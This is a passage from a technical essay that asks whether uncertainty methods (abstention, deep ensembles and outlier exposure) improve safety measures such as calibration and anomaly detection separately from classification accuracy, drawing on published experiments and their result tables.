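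The rise from 80% to 90% is not a gain in capability by the definition Hendrycks and Mazeika use, which is based on accuracy on typical tasks. If the classifier has to label all 100 photos, it still gets 80 right, and if refusals count as mistakes, it gets only 72. Comparing its 90% with the 80% of a model that answers everything would be misleading.

Accuracy on all inputs is a fairer test of capability than whether people will use a model for more work, though there is a reasonable argument for the second test. A hospital might reject a classifier that mislabels a fifth of the scans it reads, but accept one that passes some scans to a radiologist and mislabels a tenth of those it reads. Geifman and El-Yaniv recommend their method for this sort of high-stakes use. If abstention lets people use a model for work they would not otherwise have given it, the model has in one sense become more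 capable. By that standard, however, any safety improvement that makes users willing to rely on a model would be a capability gain, and hardly any useful method could satisfy the strong claim.

Abstention that is neutral by that test can still be part of a system that raises accuracy. Suppose a second model labels the 20 refused photos. It is right only 70% of the time, which is worse than the first model, but its errors are independent of the first model's. It gets 14 of the 20 right, so the pair gets 86 of 100. If the developer had sent it 20 random photos instead, the pair would have got 64 plus 14, or 78, which is worse than the first model alone. Using the confidence estimates to choose which photos to send therefore lets a weaker second model raise accuracy over all inputs by six points, without changing either model's weights.

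## Experiments with deep ensembles

Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers their squared error whenever they disagree. This guarantee does not determine how much accuracy real networks gain, or whether their uncertainty estimates improve more than they would from the accuracy gain alone.

People used ensembles to raise accuracy well before anyone tested them as a source of uncertainty estimates. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, acknowledge that ensembles of neural networks had already improved accuracy on ImageNet and in Kaggle contests. They claim novelty only for evaluating how ensembles affect uncertainty estimates. They also note that Lee and colleagues, who were aiming for accuracy, had independently found it best to train every member on the full dataset from its own random initialization.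 Since uncertainty researchers adopted a method already used to raise accuracy, it is unsurprising that accuracy rose.

### The recipe

The leading approach at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of them. Exact calculation is out of reach for large networks, and the approximations tend to be slow and awkward to implement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed something much simpler:

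1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Log loss and the Brier score both qualify.
2. Set up $M$ networks with different random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
3. Train each network separately on the whole dataset, shuffled differently each time. As an option, also train it on a slightly altered copy of each input, $x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$, which shifts every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss $\ell$. This is a form of adversarial training, and the default $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input's range.
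4. Average the predicted probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{\theta_m}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\theta_m$ denotes the weights of network $m$. Most classifiers already train on log loss, so without the optional adversarial training, the method is just to train an ordinary classifier five times and average the outputs.

An older way to make the networks in an ensemble differ is to train each one on a random resample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Random initialization and random shuffling of the data made the networks different enough without resampling.

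### Accuracy and uncertainty by number of networks

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy, log loss and the Brier score all improved as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added networks. Adversarial training helped at every ensemble size on the handwritten digits. On the house numbers it helped a single network slightly and larger ensembles even less. They lacked the compute to try it on ImageNet, so the ImageNet results show the effect of averaging alone:

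| Networks | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 6.1% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 5.3% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.836 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.6% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 4.4% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

An ensemble of ten networks is 3.5 percentage points more accurate on the images than a single network. If the baseline is a single member, deep ensembles clearly fail the strong claim.

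The uncertainty scores and the error rate improve by similar proportions. Going from one network to ten cuts the error by 16%, log loss by 18% and the Brier score by 13%, and five networks already achieve about 88% of each reduction. Since more correct answers lower both log loss and the Brier score, these figures can't show a separate improvement in the uncertainty estimates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude from the same three measures on handwritten digits that their method gives well-calibrated estimates. That conclusion doesn't follow from these measures, and the paper reports no calibration error for any image task.

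The regression experiments, in which small networks predict a number and a margin of error, are better evidence that ensembles improve uncertainty estimates separately from accuracy. On Boston house prices, the root mean squared error was 3.17 for one network and 3.28 for an ensemble of five, while log loss fell from 2.55 to 2.41. On an energy dataset, the error fell from 2.11 to 2.09 and log loss from 1.61 to 1.38. The error bars overlap in all of these comparisons, so each is weak evidence by itself. But log loss improved on most of the datasets, while the predictions barely became more accurate. A likely reason is that disagreement between the networks widened margins of error that had been too narrow.

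Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested networks on classes that were absent from training. They trained on digits and tested on letters, trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, and trained on ImageNet's dogs and tested on its other classes. To measure uncertainty they used the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Entropy on letters rose as they added networks but stayed low on digits, so the ensemble had not simply become less confident about everything. (The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.)

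The paper reports these results as histograms, without an AUROC. The main comparison was with dropout, which switches off random units in one network many times and averages the resulting predictions. The experiment doesn't rule out that a more accurate single network could have separated digits from letters just as well.

### Corrupted images

Good calibration on ordinary test images is of limited use if it disappears when the camera is out of focus. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared ensembles of ten networks with several alternatives, including a single network whose temperature they had tuned on clean images. The medians over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set were as follows, with expected calibration error in percentage points:

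| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier score | CIFAR-10 calibration error | ImageNet Brier score | ImageNet calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 12.7 | 0.733 | 10.2 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.392 | 4.9 | 0.726 | 7.2 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 3.4 | 0.754 | 4.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 3.7 | 0.667 | 3.2 |

Ensembles were also the most accurate method on corrupted images. Five networks brought most of the benefit, though adding more, up to 50, still helped.

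The calibration results are the best evidence here that ensembles improve something besides accuracy. Temperature scaling corrects a network's calibration on clean images, but it helps less as corruption gets stronger. On the worst quarter of the ImageNet corruptions, the calibration error was at least 12.9 points with temperature scaling and at least 5.3 with an ensemble, so an ensemble's confidence evidently matches its accuracy more closely.

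On ImageNet, dropout had a worse Brier score than the plain single network but less than half the calibration error. It therefore achieved much of the improvement in calibration without making the predictions better overall.

Calibration and the Brier score also gave different results on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where the model predicts whether a user will click. Ovadia and colleagues simulated change over time by randomly replacing some of the input categories. The ensemble had a better median Brier score than a single network (0.366 against 0.385) but a slightly worse expected calibration error (10.0 points against 9.7). The ensemble did better than most alternatives over most of the range on the calibration part of the Brier score, so the comparison also depends on the calibration measure. On handwritten digits, variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method,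 had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones. However, Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger problems.

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, and the extra capacity could explain its advantage. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in each layer of a single network. The wider network was no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, which they take as evidence that capacity alone doesn't explain the ensemble's calibration.

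A difference in compute weakens the check. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the compute, because each layer has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs, whereas ten networks need ten times as much. The results also cover only CIFAR, and the wide network did not match the ensemble's accuracy.

### How many networks other methods are worth

It helps to account for temperature scaling when comparing ensembles with larger networks. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) found that the ranking of methods by log loss could change with the temperature. They therefore scored every method at its best temperature and called the result the calibrated log-likelihood (CLL), where higher is better.

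They then used the deep ensemble as a yardstick. If method $m$ averages $k$ predictions, its deep ensemble equivalent is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\ge 1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{deep ensemble}}(l)\ \ge\ \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

A method that needed 50 predictions to match two separately trained networks would have a score of 2. For the comparison, Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 copies of each of four architectures on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a total of 1,024 networks, and another 50 on ImageNet.

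For the same number of predictions, deep ensembles generally beat every other method. Many popular methods needed dozens of predictions to match a handful of separately trained networks. Dropout and the approximate Bayesian methods that stay close to one trained network scored lowest. Snapshot ensembles, which save copies of one network at several points in a long training run, did better, and on CIFAR their score kept rising almost in proportion to the number of copies.

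The best method for a given amount of compute can depend on whether that compute is measured in training or in prediction. On CIFAR, snapshot ensembles and two related methods typically matched a deep ensemble's performance with two to five times fewer passes through the training data. But they had to store and run many more copies of the network, so each prediction took up to 25 times as much compute.

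Ashukha and colleagues also evaluated test-time augmentation, which needs only one network. It randomly crops and flips an image several times, runs the network on each copy and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, this came surprisingly close to a deep ensemble that averaged the same number of predictions. Combining it with deep ensembles raised accuracy but made log loss worse, because the extreme crops harmed calibration. After they readjusted the temperature, the combination beat the plain ensemble on log loss too.

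The best evidence for the weak claim is that log-likelihood correlated strongly with accuracy across the ensembles that Ashukha and colleagues tested. The correlation was above 0.86, and above 0.95 after temperature scaling. So once the temperature is corrected, which is easy to do, most of what log loss measures goes along with accuracy. The deep ensemble equivalent uses the calibrated log-likelihood, so a high score on it is weak evidence of a gain in safety separate from accuracy.

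### One larger network in place of an ensemble

An ensemble is more accurate than its members, so comparing it with one of them can't separate better uncertainty estimates from better accuracy. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues instead compared ensembles with single networks of similar performance. They used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies, and trained more to build ensembles of four networks with the same architecture.

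The shifted test images in these experiments all show classes that the networks were trained on. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 contain new photos that researchers collected using the original datasets' procedures. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its photos from ImageNet. The remaining sets contain corrupted images.

#### Whether disagreement is a special signal

Many researchers attribute an ensemble's benefits to disagreement among its members. The members all fit the same training data, so they should agree on images similar to that data, but nothing forces them to agree on unfamiliar ones. Their disagreement would then signal that an image is unfamiliar, a warning that a single network can't give by itself.

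Abe and colleagues tested this with a measure of uncertainty, $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble it splits into two parts:

$$U(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_i U(p_i)}_{\text{members' average uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The variance here is a sum over the classes. Suppose one network gives a photo a 90% probability of "dog" and another gives it 50%, with the rest on "cat". Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble averages the two predictions to 70%, which has an uncertainty of 0.42. The extra 0.08 comes from the disagreement between the networks.

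Disagreement was higher on shifted images, but the individual members were also less certain about them. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members' average uncertainty was the same. The remaining difference in disagreement was mostly a few percent or not statistically significant. A few combinations of network and artificial corruption showed bigger differences, but with no consistent pattern.

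The same test was also run on a Gaussian process, a statistical model simple enough for exact Bayesian calculation. Its equivalent of disagreement rose away from the training data, even with the other source of uncertainty held constant. In deep ensembles, by contrast, disagreement among members adds little information beyond each member's own uncertainty.

#### Matched pairs

Abe and colleagues then matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single WideResNet-18-4, a network with wider layers. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble classified 94.26% of images correctly and the wide network 94.28%, and both had a Brier score of 0.084. On the new photos of CIFAR-10.1, their accuracies were 86.10% and 86.26%, and both had a Brier score of 0.210.

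They chose the pair for its similar performance, so the tie on CIFAR-10 is expected. The result on CIFAR-10.1 is more informative. The ensemble did not outperform the single network there, as it should have if averaging four networks gave some protection against distribution shift that a single network lacks.

The ensemble and the single network it was compared with also tended to improve on the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each lowered the Brier score on each image relative to a single ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles or two single networks of equal performance. A second pair, with an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, gave similar results, although the accuracies were further apart (93.4% and 94.3%).

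#### Trend lines

Two pairs are a small sample, so Abe and colleagues also looked at the whole collection. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on shifted ones. Researchers call a model effectively robust if it does better on shifted images than this trend predicts. Suppose networks with 5% error on familiar images usually have 14% error on shifted ones. An ensemble with 5% error on familiar images would count as effectively robust only if its error on shifted ones were well below 14%.

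Ensembles did about as well on shifted images as single networks with the same accuracy on ordinary images. When error on ImageNetV2 is plotted against error on ImageNet, one straight line through both single networks and ensembles explains 99.5% of the variation. The same holds for log loss and the Brier score, at about 99% each. Ensembles of mixed architectures also followed the trend, as did methods that imitate ensembles with less computation, such as dropout. If accuracy on shifted images is the safety measure, this result directly tests the weak claim, and ensembles fail the test.

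The evidence on calibration is less clear. On CINIC-10, ensembles followed the trend for a squared calibration error. On ImageNetV2, a straight line explained only 11% of the variation because different architectures fell into two groups. For the more common expected calibration error, Abe and colleagues found no clear trend, and ensembles did somewhat better than single networks on CIFAR-10.1.

The trend lines are also a limited test of the weak claim, because each one compares a measure on shifted images with the same measure on familiar images. An ensemble could be better calibrated than an equally accurate single network on familiar images and keep that lead on shifted ones. It would then satisfy the weak claim, but it would sit exactly on the calibration trend and so would not count as effectively robust. Ruling out this possibility would require plotting calibration against accuracy.

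### Later comparisons

Abe and colleagues are more moderate than their title suggests. They agree that ensembles improve on their members, and call ensembling a reliable "black box" way to get a better model. They also concede that it is not always easy to train a single network that performs as well. This difficulty may explain the apparent conflict with Ovadia and colleagues, whose wider network gained nothing under strong corruption. Even if some larger network matches an ensemble, a network widened by an arbitrary amount may not.

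*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 review, still calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for uncertainty in deep learning. It adds, citing Rahaman and Thiery, that the ensembles' apparent advantage narrows once their individual members are properly calibrated.

*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) tests anomalies from unknown classes, which Abe and colleagues did not. It compares an ensemble of five networks with MoDEX, a single network the paper introduces, whose prediction works like a weighted mixture of experts, one for each class. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly equal, at 92.55% for the ensemble and 92.46% for MoDEX. With house numbers as the anomalies, the ensemble's detection score was 84.8 and MoDEX's was 91.6. With photos from CIFAR-100, the scores were 89.2 and 89.3.

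Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, so the seven-point margin deserves some caution. The comparison still shows that anomaly detection can vary a good deal while accuracy stays the same, and that averaging separate networks is not the only way to improve detection. Because MoDEX is a specialised method, we can't tell from this comparison how the ensemble would fare against an ordinary network with 92.5% accuracy.

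Nearly all of this evidence comes from fairly small image classifiers. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) explains that people now commonly adapt a large pretrained model to their task, and training or running several such models can take too much compute. Full ensembles have therefore mostly used moderate-sized models trained from scratch.

### Equal accuracy and equal compute

Comparisons at equal accuracy are relevant to the weak claim, but comparing models at equal compute is a better test of the strong claim, because one larger network trained with the ensemble's compute might be just as accurate. In that case, the ensemble would have added no capability beyond what the same compute could provide without it.

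Abe and colleagues cite three studies, by Kondratyuk and colleagues, Lobacheva and colleagues, and Wasay and Idreos, as evidence that in many settings one large network performs about as well as an ensemble of smaller ones with a similar total number of weights. The number of weights is only a rough guide to compute, and the two don't always perform equally well. Kondratyuk and colleagues' paper is titled *When Ensembling Smaller Models Is More Efficient than Single Large Models*. Where an ensemble outperforms a single network with equal compute, it raises capability by more than extra compute alone would, so the strong claim fails against this baseline as well.

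An ensemble improves both accuracy and safety scores compared with one of its own members. Compared with a larger network of equal accuracy, it does not improve the Brier score on shifted images in the matched pairs of Abe and colleagues. The comparison at equal accuracy therefore removes the objection that the ensemble advances capabilities, but it also removes most of the ensemble's credit for improving safety.

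How much of an ensemble's safety gain is separable from its accuracy gain depends on the safety measure. Almost none is separable when the measure is accuracy on shifted images. The separable part is probably also small for log loss and the Brier score, because calibrated log-likelihood closely follows accuracy. For anomaly detection, it is still unknown, because none of these experiments compares how well an ensemble and an ordinary network of equal accuracy detect unknown classes.

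Better calibration on corrupted images seems the most likely benefit of deep ensembles beyond higher accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of ten networks had less than half the calibration error of a single temperature-scaled network on corrupted ImageNet images. But they did not hold accuracy equal, and dropout achieved most of the same reduction with one network. A conclusive test would tune the temperatures of an ensemble and an equally accurate single network on clean images, then compare their calibration on the same corrupted images.

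## Experiments with outlier exposure and other uses of unrelated data

In the ensemble experiments, accuracy and uncertainty estimates mostly improved together. Outlier exposure is a better test of whether one can improve without the other, because its designers wanted to improve anomaly detection without changing accuracy. An ordinary classifier trains only on images that belong to one of its classes, so nothing in its training discourages it from labelling a house number "truck" with 95% confidence. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) also trained the classifier on images that belong to none of its classes.

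### The outliers and the added loss

For an image classifier, the method has four steps:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a large and varied set of unrelated images. For the CIFAR networks, this was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photos from the web, without the photos that also appear in CIFAR.
3. Train the finished network for ten more passes at a low learning rate, on familiar images and outliers together.
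4. Test it on anomalies from other datasets.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second term treats all $K$ classes as equally good answers for an outlier, so it is lowest when each class gets a probability of $1/K$. In a network that knows only cats and dogs, an outlier labelled "dog" with 99% confidence adds a loss of 2.31, while an even split adds 0.69. The weight $\lambda$ scales the second term, and Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

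Step 4 matters because a network could learn to recognise only its training outliers. The test anomalies for CIFAR included random noise, textures, house numbers and scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues used separate anomalies to choose $\lambda$, such as photos with inverted colours or photos cut into 16 squares, with the squares shuffled. Some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the same kinds of anomaly they tested on, which makes a detector look better than it would be against unfamiliar kinds of anomaly.

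### Detection gains

These experiments use the simple detector that treats low confidence as a sign of an anomaly. The false-alarm rate below is the share of ordinary images that it flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. Each figure is an average over several kinds of anomaly and ten runs.

| Familiar images | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
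|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Using sentences from Wikipedia as the outliers improved text classifiers in the same way. For a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7%.

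The outliers don't have to resemble the anomalies. Training with natural photos made the house-number network better at detecting emojis. But real and varied outliers work much better than artificial ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of the training images, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new anomalies no better than before. An earlier method, which trains a second network to generate outliers, raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and real photos then raised it to 97.2%. Quantity matters less than variety, since 50,000 photos worked almost as well as the full collection.

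The large gains are mainly on inputs that a person would find obviously out of place, and the averages obscure much smaller gains on some anomalies that look like the familiar data. When the CIFAR-100 network was tested on CIFAR-10 photos, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The Places365 network also improved little on photos from 69 unfamiliar scene categories (61.5% to 63.1%), and much of its high average comes from easier cases such as computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 41.9% to 100%. The CIFAR-10 network was an exception, improving from 87.9% to 93.3% on CIFAR-100 photos.

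Outlier exposure also works on models that have no classes. PixelCNN++ estimates how probable an image is, pixel by pixel. A version trained on CIFAR-10 tended to assign higher probabilities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC for detecting house numbers as outliers was 15.8%, far below chance. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a loss that requires familiar images to be more probable than outliers by a fixed margin, and AUROC rose to 75.8%. They did not report whether the model became better or worse at predicting ordinary images, so this result doesn't show whether outlier exposure affects capability.

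### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Hendrycks and colleagues write that they chose $\lambda$ so that its effect on classification accuracy would be negligible. The stable accuracy in their results therefore reflects that choice, and doesn't show that outlier exposure generally leaves accuracy unchanged. Their results do show that such a setting exists and that it still greatly improves detection, which is enough for a defender of the strong claim who only needs neutral progress to be possible.

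The original paper has accuracy figures only for CIFAR-10, in an appendix. Fine-tuning raised the clean error from 5.16% to 5.27%, an increase of 0.11 points, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.2 points.

In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compared outlier exposure with ordinary training on a wider range of measures. Their full tables give these results, in percent:

| Measure | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure |
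|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 4.4 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| AUROC | 91.9 | 98.4 | 77.7 | 90.3 |
| Mean corruption error | 26.4 | 25.1 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| RMS calibration error, clean images | 6.4 | 6.9 | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| RMS calibration error, corrupted images | 22.7 | 13.0 | 31.2 | 13.8 |

Of the eight methods in these tables, outlier exposure has the highest AUROC and the highest clean error on both datasets. The losses in accuracy are small, and even the 0.6-point loss on CIFAR-100 could be chance, because the sampling error with 10,000 test images is about 0.4 points at a clean error of 21.3%. But there is no sign of an accuracy gain on either dataset, so the strong claim holds here.

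This also makes the weak claim easy to check. If more accurate networks tend to detect anomalies better, a network that has lost a little accuracy should detect them slightly worse. Instead, AUROC rose by 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.6 on CIFAR-100. Unless the trend line slopes steeply downwards, we can tell that accuracy doesn't explain these gains without estimating the line. None of the ensemble results separates safety from accuracy this clearly.

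Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Both sets of accuracy figures also come from small images. The original paper includes no accuracy figure for Places365, its largest dataset, with 1.8 million photos, and the PixMix comparisons on ImageNet omit outlier exposure.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a later and larger benchmark for anomaly detection, compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. It also introduces tests of "full-spectrum" detection, in which a detector has to flag new classes while still accepting familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, such as a blurred dog. Outlier exposure may be less suited to this. On corrupted images it greatly reduced the calibration error with almost no change in accuracy, most likely because it lowered the network's confidence. Lower confidence on a blurred dog is appropriate if the network often misclassifies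 blurred dogs, but it also makes a detector that relies on confidence more likely to reject the dog as an anomaly.

### Training with outliers from the start

The appendix that supports neutrality also contains the first evidence against it. Hendrycks and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network with outliers from the start, instead of adding them to a finished network. Its clean error was 4.26%, 0.9 points lower than the 5.16% from ordinary training. It was also the better detector, with a false-alarm rate of 6.15%, against 9.50% for the fine-tuned version. The appendix gives the same two figures for calibration error, which looks like a copying mistake.

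Hendrycks and colleagues say they used fine-tuning elsewhere, which didn't change accuracy much, because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory. A developer with compute to spare would have good reason to train from scratch, and would get the extra accuracy along with the better detector. However, this comparison doesn't hold compute equal, and it covers one dataset.

PixMix describes outlier exposure as fine-tuning in one place, but in another it gives a single schedule of 100 epochs for all its CIFAR training. If the researchers trained from scratch, the small loss of accuracy in their tables conflicts with the gain reported in the appendix of the original outlier exposure paper.

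Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, provide a better-controlled comparison. Their loss is the one above, with an even split as the target for every outlier, but their purpose was to raise accuracy. They trained from scratch and kept the batch size and the number of steps the same with and without outliers. Half of each batch consisted of outliers, so the network with outliers saw its labelled images half as often. It still did better in most cases:

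| Task | Labelled images | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 65.44% | 72.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 94.46% | 95.20% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 64 × 64 pixels | 100 | 37.90% | 42.18% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 64 × 64 pixels | 9,894 | 86.93% | 87.88% |

The outliers were photos from 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and from the other 990 ImageNet classes for the ImageNet task. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose, from 74.87% to 75.65% in one of the paper's tables and 76.30% in another.

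The figures are averages over five runs. Lee and colleagues recorded the highest test accuracy that each network reached during training, which overstates every network's accuracy and could overstate some more than others. This might matter for a gain of 0.7 points, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of seven points.

#### Why unrelated images can help

If most of the cats in a training set are on sofas and most of the dogs are on lawns, a network may learn to rely on the background. Also training it on photos of empty sofas and lawns, with a target of 50% for each class, would teach it that the background is poor evidence.

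Lee and colleagues analyse a simple model of this. Suppose the network judges a photo by two features, $z_1$ for the shape of the animal and $z_2$ for the background, and gives "dog" the probability $\sigma(w_1z_1+w_2z_2)$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. If the target is one half, the gradient of the log loss for each weight is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_j}=\Big(\sigma(w_1z_1+w_2z_2)-\tfrac12\Big)z_j$$

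Suppose the outliers have backgrounds but no animals, so that $z_1$ is small and zero on average. The gradient for $w_1$ then averages roughly zero, and training on outliers barely changes $w_1$. The output depends almost entirely on $w_2z_2$, so the bracket has the same sign as $w_2z_2$ and the gradient for $w_2$ has the same sign as $w_2$. Since training moves each weight against its gradient, $w_2$ shrinks towards zero.

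This argument assumes that outliers contain the misleading features but not the useful ones. If the outliers included wolves and foxes, training on them would also reduce the weight the model gives to animal shape. Lee and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict which outliers will help with a given task. Photos from sources similar to the training data generally worked best. Images of cartoon characters and house numbers both helped when the model trained on only 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, but made no difference when it trained on all 50,000.

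The argument also implies that a network with no misleading features to unlearn will gain nothing. Lee and colleagues tested this with ten dog breeds at 64 × 64 pixels, which removes much of the detail that distinguishes the breeds. With the full training set, accuracy was 75.77% without outliers and 75.17% with photos from other ImageNet classes as outliers. At 160 × 160 pixels, adding the outliers raised accuracy from 81.22% to 83.16%. They conclude that outliers help with overfitting, when a network has learned accidental features of its training set, but not with underfitting, when it has failed to learn enough.

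#### A safety method that helped accuracy more than safety

Lee and colleagues also added outliers to adversarial training. The safety measure here is accuracy on images altered by an attacker, so the safety gain and the capability gain are in the same unit. With one form of adversarial training on CIFAR-100, outliers raised accuracy on clean images from 58.84% to 63.07%. Accuracy under a standard attack rose by about as much, from 30.24% to 34.23%. Under the strongest set of attacks it rose only from 26.91% to 27.83%, less than a quarter of the gain on clean images. Other forms of adversarial training gave different results. In one case on CIFAR-10, outliers lowered clean accuracy from 87.48% to 86.63% but raised accuracy under the strongest attacks from 48.29% to 49.98%.

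### Random labels for the outliers

*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2021) uses outliers with a different aim, to train accurate classifiers on data with many wrong labels. Such data is common when labels come from web searches or hurried crowd workers. Networks tend to learn the true patterns first and then memorise the wrong labels, so their accuracy on new images falls late in training.

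Their method gives every outlier a random class label and draws a new one in each pass. A photo of a bridge might be a "cat" in one pass and a "truck" in the next. This looks quite unlike outlier exposure, but on average it is the same thing. If each of the $K$ classes is equally likely to be the label $\tilde y$, the expected loss on an outlier is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\big[-\log p_{\tilde y}(x')\big]=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\log p_k(x')$$

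which is exactly the loss that outlier exposure adds. The only difference is the randomness around the average. Wei and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the training images wrong labels:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.87% | 54.64% |
| Outlier exposure | 78.12% | 94.24% |
| Outliers with changing random labels | 86.29% | 96.67% |

Outlier exposure turned a detector that was barely better than chance into a good one and left accuracy almost unchanged. This result, from researchers who did not invent the method, supports the view that outlier exposure has little effect on accuracy. However, a small change to the same loss added eight points of accuracy and improved detection a little further.

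Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the network can never memorise labels that keep changing, but trying to do so uses capacity it would otherwise spend memorising wrong labels. The second is that the changing labels push the weights in random directions, which may keep training from settling on a fragile solution. The comparison with outlier exposure favours the second explanation, because the average push on the weights is the same in both methods. The images have to be unrelated. Accuracy fell when Wei and colleagues gave random labels to extra images of the familiar classes, presumably because those labels contradicted the real ones.

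Adding outliers raises accuracy only when wrong labels have lowered it. In an experiment with correct training labels, a small number of outliers with fixed random labels reduced accuracy, while a larger number did no harm but never helped. The gain is also smaller when another method has already offset much of the effect of wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels, random outliers raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 86.93% to 91.06%, but that of a specialised method only from 92.68% to 93.85%.

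The same pattern holds for real labelling errors on a larger scale. On a million clothing photos with labels from the web, adding outliers to ordinary training raised the best accuracy from 70.17% to 72.47%. Adding them to one of the strongest existing methods for handling wrong labels raised it from 74.32% to 74.89%.

### What decides whether accuracy changes

Training on outliers can correct little in a network that has had plenty of correctly labelled data, because the network has learned few accidental features or wrong labels. It can change even less if developers add the outliers only in a short final stage and choose their loss weight to protect accuracy. Outlier exposure as published meets all these conditions on CIFAR-10, and it is about as close to capability-neutral as a method that changes a network's parameters can be.

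Accuracy rose under different conditions, when the outliers were present throughout training and the network had few labelled images. It rose more when many labels were wrong and the outliers had random labels that kept changing. Scarce and wrong labels are both common, since labelled data are expensive and large datasets from the web contain many errors. The researchers' aims also matter, because Wei and colleagues chose the weight on the outliers by its effect on accuracy in held-out data, whereas the inventors of outlier exposure chose theirs to keep accuracy unchanged.

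Lee and colleagues note that anomaly-detection researchers had already trained networks to be uncertain on outliers, and had regarded any rise in accuracy as a side effect. Using this training to raise accuracy required no new loss function. Evidence that anomaly-detection methods could improve capabilities in this way was in print a year before Hendrycks and Mazeika completed their risk questionnaire for outlier exposure, but the questionnaire does not mention it. The accuracy gains are modest on full, clean datasets, so the externality is not serious there.

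### Confidence about a model's own mistakes

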